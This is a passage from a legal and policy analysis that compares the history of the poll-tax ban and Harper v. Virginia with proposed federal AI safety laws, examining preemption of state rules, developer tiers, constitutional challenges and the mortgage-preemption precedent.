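Bruce Ackerman and Jennifer Nou of Yale Law School came closest to making this case in "Canonizing the Civil Rights Revolution: The People and the Poll Tax" (*Northwestern University Law Review*, 2009). According to the abstract posted on Legal History Blog in 2008, they argue that *Harper* "erased the significance of earlier decisions" by Congress, the president and the public. Those decisions were the amendment and section 10 of the Voting Rights Act, in which Congress condemned the tax and directed the attorney general to challenge it in court.

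Their best evidence is a draft dissent that the Court never published. *Voter Identification and the Forgotten Civil Rights Amendment* (Wright, 2020) reports that when *Harper* first reached the justices early in 1965, they voted six to three to let the tax stand. On 4 March Justice Arthur Goldberg circulated the dissent, which Warren and Douglas joined. He argued that *Breedlove* predated the Court's newer equal protection decisions on voting, and that Congress had limited the amendment to federal elections as a compromise and had not meant to approve the tax in state elections.

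Three days later, on "Bloody Sunday", Alabama police attacked civil rights marchers at Selma with clubs and tear gas. Wright reports that Justices Black, White and Brennan changed their votes the next day, producing a majority against the tax. Black's change is hard to reconcile with his 1966 dissent. He may have agreed only to hear full argument before deciding.

Goldberg had left the Court by the time it heard that argument, and Douglas wrote the opinion. Ackerman and Nou (2012), in *Paying for Ballots*, argue that the amendment helped to win the case. They complain that Douglas left it out of the opinion, although Goldberg had "relied heavily on the 24th Amendment" and the government's brief had stressed it. But the amendment had been in force for more than a year when six justices voted to uphold the tax, so it had not persuaded them by itself.

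The large majorities in Congress make it conceivable that a broader ban could have passed in 1962, but ratification left less room. The amendment needed 38 states and had exactly 38 when it took effect, none of them among the five that Congress counted as poll tax states. Vermont, one of the 38, still had a tax requirement of its own that a wider ban would have ended. The next state to ratify was Virginia, in 1977, but this delay does not prove that the remaining states would have refused, because states have little reason to ratify an amendment already in force. Still, a wider ban could not have lost many supporting states and been ratified.

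A statute would have bypassed the states. Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, advised President Kennedy that one would be "quicker and as simple", according to the Amendments Project's *The Curious Case of Amendment XXIV*. Congress had a precedent in a 1942 law that exempted members of the armed forces from poll taxes in federal elections in wartime. But that law counts against the stepping-stone argument, because it was a partial rule with plenty of public sympathy behind it, and Congress still took another twenty years to offer civilians the same exemption.

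Few of the people involved seem to have seen the amendment as a first step toward a wider ban. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, urged senators to vote against it. Judging by one senator's reply, he feared it would be stuck in state legislatures for forty years. Wright, following Ackerman and Nou, suggests that Holland hoped for much the same outcome, and that he offered an amendment because he thought a statute might pass and expected the states to reject an amendment. Holland supported segregation and later opposed the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, but he had also helped repeal Florida's poll tax in 1937. He may have disliked the tax but disliked federal statutes on voting even more.

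The states ratified in 17 months, so if Wilkins and Holland did expect failure, they were wrong. Blackman thinks supporters planned to deal with federal elections first and state elections later. His evidence is Katzenbach's testimony to Congress in 1965, which came after ratification and reveals little about anyone's plans in 1962.

### The amendment as permission

Virginia's lawyers drew the opposite lesson from the same history, telling the Court in *Harper* that Congress had considered state elections and deliberately left them out. They cited the House committee's report, which said that states could go on charging the tax in their own elections, and Holland's statements to the same effect. They argued that a law forbidding work on Sunday permits work on Monday, and that ending the tax in state elections would require another amendment.

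Critics of *Harper* have since made similar arguments. Law professor Joerg Knipprath wrote in Constituting America's *Amendment XXIV, Section 2* that if the Fourteenth Amendment already banned all poll taxes, Congress and the states did not need to adopt the Twenty-Fourth. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, finds "no textual basis for this stark reversal" because the Twenty-Fourth Amendment covered only federal elections.

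But the inference from silence has a weak step, because a ban on Sunday work does not repeal an existing law against Monday work. The federal government made essentially this argument in *Harper*, saying that Congress had limited the amendment as a political compromise and that nothing in the legislative record suggested any intention to narrow the Fourteenth Amendment. The argument succeeds only if the Fourteenth Amendment did forbid the tax. The Court had denied that in *Breedlove* and had to reconsider the question, which the Twenty-Fourth Amendment's silence left open.

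Ackerman's wider theory is that Americans sometimes change their Constitution through sustained political decisions, which he calls constitutional moments, as well as through formal amendments. McGinnis (2014), reviewing a later book of Ackerman's in *Enduring Text vs Embedded Moments*, objects that such a moment gives later courts no definite text to apply. The poll tax illustrates his point. The ratified text covers only federal elections, so anyone who reads it as a national decision against all poll taxes has to look beyond the words.

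Congress was also divided over whether the Voting Rights Act should ban poll taxes entirely. The Senate Judiciary Committee put a full ban into the bill and the party leaders took it out, according to the archive page for Kennedy (1965), *Edward M. Kennedy Poll Tax Amendment*. Kennedy's attempt to restore it failed ten months before *Harper*. Some of that reluctance was practical. Katzenbach feared that if Congress banned the tax and the Court later struck down the ban, people who had stopped paying would be unable to vote.

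Strauss raises a different doubt about Ackerman's theory in *The Neo-Hamiltonian Temptation*. He argues that courts have established many settled constitutional principles without waiting for popular agreement. The principle in *Harper* may be one of them.

### What the record can show about cause

The amendment, Goldberg's draft, the violence at Selma and the Court's new decisions on equal voting power all came within about two years, so no historian can test whether the tax would have survived without one of them. The amendment had little direct effect on state elections. Arkansas gave up its tax in 1964, after ratification, according to EBSCO's *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections*, but the other four states kept theirs. In lawsuits that Congress had ordered in section 10, judges struck down the Texas and Alabama taxes on due process and Fifteenth Amendment grounds.

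The amendment probably made the remaining poll taxes look like an anomaly, and it gave Goldberg another argument. But ending them also required a separate constitutional right and a change of mind among the justices. A single case cannot show that partial rules generally lead to full ones.

The resulting bans differ in strength. The amendment forbids a poll tax outright in federal elections, but the ban in state elections rests on the equal protection clause, which Wright points out courts often apply by weighing a voter's burden against the state's interests. The Court did so in *Crawford v. Marion County* (2008), when it upheld Indiana's photo identification requirement for voters. Wright, like Ackerman and Nou, thinks the justices should also have considered the Twenty-Fourth Amendment. When a court completes a partial rule by relying on another law, the people it adds may get weaker protection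 than those the original rule covered.

### Why *Harper* has no counterpart for AI

Congress could widen a partial federal AI law, and so could an agency that Congress had authorized to write rules. States could regulate what the law left out, if it let them. The courts, which struck down the poll tax in state elections, are the least likely to extend an AI law.

Annie Harper and the other Virginia challengers had a right against their own state, which was charging them to vote, and the judges could protect that right by ordering the state to stop. A person whom a federal AI law left unprotected would instead complain that a private developer had endangered them and that no government had prevented it. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private companies, so it offers no claim against the developer.

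It offers very little against the government either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua, but left the boy in his custody. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. His mother sued the county for failing to protect him. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the county, holding that the due process clause limits what a state may do to people but does not require it to protect them from one another. The main exception is for people the state has confined, such as prisoners. If the Constitution did not oblige officials to rescue a child they knew was in danger, it is very unlikely to oblige a legislature to regulate AI developers.

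An argument from unequal treatment would probably fail too. Each state owes equal protection to people "within its jurisdiction", so a Texan cannot complain that California protects Californians better. Courts also usually allow a legislature to regulate some businesses and spare others. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that restricted opticians but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, because a legislature may tackle a problem "one step at a time". A court would very likely apply the same reasoning to a federal AI law that covered only the largest developers.

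The exception is AI that a state itself uses. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. As in *Harper*, the state itself did the harm. The ruling would help someone whom a welfare agency wrongly turned down because of its model, but not someone hurt in a cyberattack that a private company's model made possible.

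### Tort suits as a partial substitute

People injured by a product can usually sue its maker under state tort law, even if no statute regulates that product. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the maker owed them a duty of care and caused their injury by failing to take reasonable care. People injured by AI could bring such suits against developers that a federal AI law doesn't cover.

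In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on what a developer owes its users.

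Tort law is much weaker against the harms that the frontier acts address. A suit normally follows an injury, which is too late if the injury is a mass-casualty attack. If a criminal uses a model to commit the attack, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable. Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets and insurance has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one.

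Lawsuits and regulation can strengthen each other, though. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, an injured person can use the document as evidence of carelessness. The threat of a suit may also improve audits. Bullock predicts that under the Illinois act, only the possibility of tort liability will eventually discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. He considers this a defect because audit quality would then depend on lawsuits that may never come.

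Congress could also weaken this substitute while passing a safety law. In March 2026, the White House proposed that states should not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If courts read such a clause to cover damages, it would block many tort suits over serious crimes that a model had helped someone commit.

### How lawsuits could widen the gap

In *Harper*, the people left out of the partial rule had a constitutional claim. With AI, the developers have the more promising claims, which they can use to remove state laws that fill a federal gap. The Justice Department can support them, and Trump's December 2025 order gave it a task force to do so.

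Colorado was an early target. After xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's algorithmic discrimination law, the Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law violated the equal protection clause, which Douglas had used to strike down the poll tax. The legislature passed its lighter replacement before a court issued a final ruling, so a lawsuit can narrow state regulation even if neither side wins.

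California has so far kept its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued over that law too, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

Neither law is a frontier safety act. All three frontier safety acts still stood in early December 2026. A challenge to them would probably rely on interstate commerce or free speech, and the free speech argument is the greater threat to them.

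#### Interstate commerce

Courts have long held that the commerce clause limits states even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, for example. Developers could argue that a California safety law in effect controls how companies train models in other states.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. The producers said the ban would force farmers across the country to rebuild their barns. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies behave in other states. The Court also ruled, five to four, that the producers could not go ahead with their claim that the law's costs to interstate trade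 clearly outweighed its benefits to California.

That leaves developers a narrow opening, because most of the justices accepted that courts may sometimes weigh costs and benefits in this way. But the frontier acts impose the same duties on companies inside and outside the state, and publishing a safety framework costs far less than rebuilding thousands of barns. California lost an earlier pig case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, because Congress had written a preemption clause. No such clause protected the producers in *Ross*.

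#### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and the frontier acts make developers publish documents about risk. A state may usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, but courts are much less likely to uphold a law that requires it to state opinions.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, used that distinction against another California law, which made large platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that requiring those reports probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to take positions on contested political subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law.

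A developer could say the same of a catastrophic risk assessment, since experts disagree about whether such risks are real. The state would reply that it is asking about hazards in the company's own product, as it might ask a chemical manufacturer, not about political views. The state's argument seems stronger, particularly for tests that a developer has already run. The confidential incident reports are even easier to defend, because they concern events and the company does not have to tell the public anything.

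If developers did win on this ground, the ruling would limit Congress too. Congress can authorise state rules that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, or impose the same rules itself, but the First Amendment binds it as well as the states. A ruling that California may not require published risk assessments would probably prevent Congress from requiring them too, and neither level of government could then close the gap by passing another disclosure law.

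### Whether a weak federal law would become permanent

Congress could still complete its own rule by passing a stronger one later. Bullock's essay on the June draft includes an argument for and an argument against expecting Congress to do so.

He fears that the draft would lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework indefinitely, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI safety laws, and the draft would have stopped them from doing so. This assumes that Congress would renew the draft's three-year preemption clause, whereas the FRONTIER Act's clause would not need renewing. Bullock, by contrast, thinks that even a badly run programme would supply the "statutory bones" of an effective one. Incident reports would show officials where the law was failing, and Congress would find it easier to amend a statute than to write a new one during a crisis.

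An agency's power to strengthen the rules by itself would depend on what Congress had written. Bullock points out that the June draft gave auditors wide access to a developer's safety work but left unclear what would happen if they found it inadequate, so the developer might have been free to ignore them. The Commerce Department could have tried to fix this by regulation, but he warns that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

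American drug regulation is the encouraging precedent. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that power to hold up thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. An existing agency had limited the harm and made the case for a stronger law. But Congress acted each time only after a disaster, and a law on catastrophic risk is supposed to prevent disasters.

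Chemical regulation went worse, even with an agency in place. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without safety tests. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it because the agency had not met the act's demanding standard of proof. Congress did not substantially strengthen the act until 2016.

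In the meantime, states had passed their own chemical safety laws, which the 1976 act mostly allowed. Manufacturers began to want a national standard, and in 2016 they accepted stronger federal powers in a bargain that also gave them more protection from new state rules. A federal AI law that blocked state laws from its first day would already give developers that protection, so they would have less reason to accept a stronger law later.

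## When federal law blocks state rules but covers fewer developers

The Twenty-Fourth Amendment left states free to abolish their own poll taxes, as Vermont did in 1966. A federal AI law that preempts state rules takes away the similar freedom to go further than federal law. The equivalent in 1964 would have been an amendment that banned poll taxes in federal elections and forbade state legislatures to repeal them in state elections.

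Congress could do something similar with AI by regulating a few large developers and barring states from regulating any. A preemptive law leaves no gap if every developer it frees from a state rule gets a comparable federal one. Both texts that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in 2026 left a gap, because they barred states from regulating many developers and gave those developers no federal duties.

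### "Specifically regulating the development"

Section 121 of the June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

The clause was broad mainly because of the word "any". The draft defined a model as a set of numerical values calculated from training data by a machine-learning process, which covers a spam filter or a hospital's tumour detector as well as a frontier model. The federal duties were much narrower, because a company counted as a frontier developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had taken in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A firm that trained a small diagnostic model would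 have had no frontier duties, and no state could have made a rule specifically about how the firm trained it.

States would have kept their general laws, their common-law remedies and their power over what happens "upon or after" deployment. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, adjusting the model's parameters and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

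The start of deployment is harder to identify for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Most of the draft defined deploying a model as making it available "to a third party", but section 121 had its own definition, which omitted those words. A state could have argued that a company deploys a model as soon as its own engineers start working with it, and that state rules on internal use would remain in force. The company would have answered that its engineers were still evaluating the model, which counts as development.

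Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. No existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent. He thinks they would probably strike down any law whose main function is to regulate development, and any law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models, even if the state wrote it as a rule on deployment. One case he cites is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the California pig case.

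On that reading, the clause would have blocked much more than the three frontier acts. Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly have struck down several other measures, including Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law and a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, which apply to the companies that operate them. Such a law would look like a rule on deployment if an operator could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, but like a rule on development if only retraining the model would work. Its validity might therefore change when engineers found a better filter.

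The findings in section 121 offer some support for a narrower reading. They gave the section's purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, while Idaho's law targeted harm to children. According to Bullock, a few commentators thought the clause would reach only the three frontier acts and later laws like them. But the Washington Examiner reported that Trahan's own office expected the draft to preempt California's law on training-data summaries, which is not a frontier safety act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said only that the language "could" preempt several state laws on developers, including the frontier acts.

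### The three areas in section 9

The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), replaced this broad clause with a list of subjects. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. The July text is still the most careful attempt so far to block only what federal law replaces. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes section 9 as matching preemption "to the governance functions the Act occupies".

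The House of Representatives text, as introduced, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas.

"Frontier AI risk transparency" covers what a developer discloses to a state, the public or anyone else, including its policies for managing catastrophic risks, its test results and methods, and a model's capabilities or training where these bear on such risks. A state could not require a safety framework like the one in SB 53.

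The area for auditing and independent verification covers assessments of a developer's catastrophic-risk work by anyone other than the developer. It would block Illinois's yearly audits and probably California's new verification system. It also seems to rule out inspections by the state itself, since state inspectors are outsiders too. The area also includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that a developer obtain a certificate, a registration or "other approval" in connection with training or releasing a model, so a state could not require licenses for dangerous models.

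The area for incident reporting covers reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", such as stolen model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm and the failure of a safety measure. Although its heading refers to frontier AI, the text does not limit these incidents to frontier models or catastrophic risks. If a state required companies that sell diagnostic software to report dangerous errors to its health department, a developer could argue that section 9 forbids the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly warned that drafting problems could extend the preemption to patient and consumer safety laws.

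The definition of a developer is just as broad, covering any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, for its own use or for others. It excludes only entities that solely deploy a model, and it sets no minimum for revenue or computing power.

The bill lists four exceptions. States keep their generally applicable laws, provided these do not target AI developers. They can regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they place no substantive obligations on developers about how a model is developed or released. They can pass laws that specifically protect minors from harm from the use of AI, and they can set rules for how their own agencies buy and use AI.

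#### What the three areas omit

Section 9 blocks state rules that require disclosures, outside assessments and incident reports. It does not mention rules on how a developer must behave, which are stricter. Read literally, it would stop California from requiring a company to publish how it protects model weights, but would let California require the company to encrypt them. A state could also revive the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047.

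Developers would have a second argument against such laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a federal safety rule that let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court held that the statute's express preemption clause did not block a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, but it still ruled 5–4 for Honda because the suit conflicted with a choice that federal officials had deliberately left open. The FRONTIER Act leaves the first decision on releasing a risky model to its developer, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised. A developer could cite *Geier* to argue that a state ban on releasing certain models would take away a choice that Congress had given developers.

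Section 5 of the bill would separately make licensed independent verification organisations immune, under federal and state law, from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The organisations that assess the biggest developers would therefore face little risk from tort suits, and the bill would rely on the Commerce Department to revoke the licences of bad ones.

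### The doubt over "new"

The bill bars states from imposing "new" substantive obligations but does not define "new." The word has at least three possible readings, with very different consequences.

"New" could refer to time, in which case states could keep the laws they had when Congress acted but could not add to them. SB 53 would survive. The Illinois audits probably would too, since the legislature adopted them in 2026, even though they start in 2028. New York's financial regulator could enforce the RAISE Act but might have to stop writing rules under it, because a later rule could create a new obligation.

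"New" could also mean additional to federal law. A state could then require a company to publish the same framework that the federal act requires, and sue if it did not, but could not demand anything more. This reading would limit states most when federal law requires little of a developer. If a developer has no federal duty to publish a framework, a state could not impose one, because that duty would be additional.

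The sponsors apparently intended the word to have almost no effect. Their summary repeats it but also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the clause's targets. The clause bans "enforcing" as well as "adopting" state requirements, which supports their reading because it suggests that laws already in force are at risk.

But a court would start with the text, and several current justices give little weight to what legislators write about a bill. If Congress wanted to block every state duty in the three areas, it had no reason to include the word "new". Still, the states could not count on the traditional presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law, because in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause.

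The sponsors' reading would also open a temporary gap in the rules for the largest companies, because section 9 would take effect at once and the federal requirements would start later. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have had until 30 June to create a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would not have needed a federal safety framework until 1 January 2028. During that year OpenAI could have taken its framework off its website without breaking state or federal law.

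### Which developers owe federal duties

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also owes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
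| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

Revenue and spending are totaled over the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A developer must pass both tests to reach a higher tier, so a company with high spending but little revenue stays in the lowest tier. The $50 million revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in annual revenue that SB 53 requires for a developer to count as "large."

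The spending test is harder to meet. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours of high-end chip time, which would cost $70 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Staff, failed experiments and data would add a good deal, but a company could train a frontier model and still spend much less than $1 billion in three years.

An official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires the official to set them where they will cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the 10^26 threshold. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model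 performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 operations would take about one-eighth as many two years later. Models that fell below the threshold in this way would not be covered until Congress changed the statute.

### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate how these rules fit together. Alder has earned $30 million in the past 36 months, spent $4 billion on AI and trained a model above 10^26 operations. Birch has earned $80 million, spent $2 billion and also trained a model above the threshold. Cedar has trained a capable model, its largest so far, with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The last row of the table follows the sponsors' reading of "new".

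| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | None |
| Federal duties | Transparency and incident reports | The same, plus a framework, yearly audits, internal-use summaries and registration | None |
| Federal emergency orders | Apply | Apply | Do not apply |
| Duties under SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports | None |
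| Could states require a framework or an audit? | No | No | Probably |
| Could states require incident reports? | No | No | Probably not |

#### Birch

Birch would face stricter rules under the federal bill than it does in California. Its revenue is well below $500 million a year, so SB 53 treats it as an ordinary frontier developer and does not require it to write a framework, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require both a framework and a yearly audit. Californians would gain more protection than they lost, although states could no longer go further, for example by requiring the continuing assessment that the bill reserves for very large developers.

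#### Alder

Alder has spent twice as much as Birch on AI but would have far fewer duties, because it has earned $20 million less than the threshold. Such a company is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

The bill would still improve on SB 53 in one respect. Alder is too small for SB 53's main penalty clause, but the bill's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, counted daily, would apply to every frontier developer.

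The loss would come later. Alder would not have to write a framework, hire an auditor or send the government regular summaries of how it uses its models internally, and states could not impose any of those duties. A state could still sue Alder under general tort law, set conditions when its own agencies bought Alder's products and protect children who used them. But these powers matter less for Alder because it has few customers.

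The bill tests revenue on the first day of every month, so Alder would probably pass the $50 million threshold soon after it started selling its model widely. It would then have at least 90 days to publish a framework. The gap would close soon after a successful launch but stay open for as long as Alder used its best model only internally.

The June draft would have handled Alder's case worse. Alder had less than $50 million in revenue, so it would not have been a frontier developer and would have had no federal frontier duties, while states would have lost their power over its training. The draft would have covered Birch only if it had earned more than $50 million of its revenue in the previous calendar year.

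#### Cedar

Cedar has no duties under either the federal bill or SB 53, since both use the same computing threshold. But California could amend its law next year to lower the threshold to 10^25 and require Cedar to publish a framework. Whether section 9 would block that change depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk arising from "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". Cedar is not a frontier developer and its model is not a frontier model, so under this definition the model would pose no catastrophic risk even if it helped somebody kill a thousand people. The transparency and auditing areas both depend on the term, so California could argue that a framework or an audit for Cedar falls outside them.

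Cedar would point out that section 9 applies to all "artificial intelligence developers" and refers throughout to "an AI model". If the drafters had wanted to protect only frontier developers, they could have used the term they had already defined. A judge might read "catastrophic risks" in section 9 as describing a type of harm, whichever model causes it. California's argument is probably better, because courts normally apply a statute's own definitions and the headings of all three areas begin with "Frontier AI", but the state might spend years in court proving it.

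California's position on incident reports is much weaker. That area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not depend on catastrophic risk. If thieves stole the weights of Cedar's model, the bill would not require Cedar to report the theft to the federal government, and section 9 would probably stop California from requiring a report to the state. This is the clearest state gap in the bill, and the drafters may well have created it by accident. They could close it by replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model".

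#### A large company with a small AI budget

A developer could also lose a framework duty it already has, which none of the three examples shows. A manufacturer with $2 billion in yearly revenue might train one frontier model and spend $600 million on AI over three years. SB 53 would classify it as a large frontier developer and require a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the manufacturer would have spent less than $1 billion on AI. If section 9 displaced SB 53, the company could withdraw its framework, and no state could make it write another. Few such companies exist now, but cheaper computing will make them more common.

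### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier act includes such a power. It covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, so it would apply to Alder.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would usually lapse after 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation, counted daily, and someone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to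 ten years.

For Alder, this power partly makes up for the missing duties. But the secretary can act only on danger that somebody has noticed. A very large developer would have its work examined by a verification organization, which would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Alder would have no such organization, so the government would learn about its unreleased models mainly from incident reports, which Alder would have to file only after something had gone wrong, and from members of the public who used the bill's reporting channel. A state audit requirement could have provided an earlier warning, but section 9 would forbid it.

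An order must concern a frontier model, so it could not normally reach Cedar. But unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, and the bill sets no minimum size for these derived models. If Cedar built such a model, the order would cover the model, but it would bind Cedar itself only if Cedar knew of the order and was acting together with the restricted model's developer.

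Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. After an action like the June export controls on Anthropic, the affected company could ask a court whether the government had acted on that ground without following section 8. This restriction names only federal officials, so it does not expressly stop a state from ordering a dangerous model offline. A developer would probably argue that such an order conflicted with the federal system, and *Geier* would support that argument.

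### Evidence from mortgage lending

A federal banking rule has produced a gap of this kind, though no AI law has yet. In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending, or making loans on terms that exploit the borrower. It restricted practices such as charging people for repaying a mortgage early or persuading them to refinance when they gained nothing. More than twenty states followed with laws of varying strength.

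In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most state rules on mortgage lending. It replaced those rules with a much shorter federal standard, which barred national banks from making a loan based mainly on the house's foreclosure value, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. The OCC also applied the exemption to the banks' mortgage subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Independent mortgage companies remained subject to state law.

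Lenders in the same state now worked under different rules, which created a natural experiment. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White, compared mortgages from national banks with those from lenders still bound by state law, before and after the 2004 rule, and accounted for the strength of each state's law.

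An invented example shows why the study needed several comparisons. Suppose that in states with strong laws, defaults on national banks' new loans rose from 6 to 10 in every 100 after the rule, while defaults at other lenders rose from 8 to 10. The rise at national banks would not be enough to show that the rule caused it, because house prices were about to fall everywhere. But defaults rose by two more per 100 loans at national banks than at the other lenders. If defaults changed by the same amount at both groups in states with weak laws or none, general differences between banks and other lenders would not explain the extra two, and preemption would be a more likely cause.

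Ding and his colleagues did find that default risk rose in relative terms on national banks' loans in states with strong laws, though the increase varied by type of mortgage. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, found changes in the loans themselves by comparing national banks in states with and without such laws. After the rule, the banks in states with these laws made many more loans with prepayment penalties, which the laws had restricted. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors, still bound by state law, responded by offering more of the risky features it allowed. AI developers also compete closely, so a company like Alder could put similar pressure on rivals that had to pay for audits.

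#### Objections to the evidence

The OCC denied that preemption had caused the crisis. In 2008 it listed the subprime lenders with the most foreclosures in each of the ten worst-hit metropolitan areas. The lists included only 21 companies. States alone had supervised 12 of them, which accounted for nearly 60% of the loans and foreclosures. Large independent lenders such as New Century had state licences and still failed. This is a good reason not to blame preemption for the whole crisis, but it does not contradict the finding that preemption made some national banks' loans riskier. It also shows that states do not always regulate well when left in charge.

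The cause is also in doubt. States that passed strong lending laws may have had different housing markets from states that did not, in ways the researchers could not fully measure. National banks changed their business during the boom for reasons unrelated to the OCC. Comparing them with other lenders in the same state removes some of these differences but not all.

The mortgage evidence applies to AI only in part. The OCC removed existing state rules and put little in their place, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give large developers substantial federal duties. The mortgage results are therefore most relevant to companies like Alder and Cedar, on which the bill would impose few or no duties. Researchers would also find it much harder to detect a bad effect in AI. Mortgage defaults run into the millions, while the disasters that frontier laws address may never happen or may happen once. Section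 9 would also bind every state and protect every developer, so no group would remain under the old rules for comparison.

#### The 2010 reform

Congress narrowed the OCC's exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, six and a half years after the agency had issued it and nearly two years after the financial system almost collapsed. The act ended preemption for national banks' subsidiaries. For the banks themselves, it limited preemption mainly to state consumer finance laws that discriminate against national banks or that prevent or "significantly interfere" with the use of their powers, and it told the OCC to decide case by case. It also required mortgage lenders nationwide to check whether borrowers could repay, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which could set further rules. States could adopt stricter rules than the bureau's.

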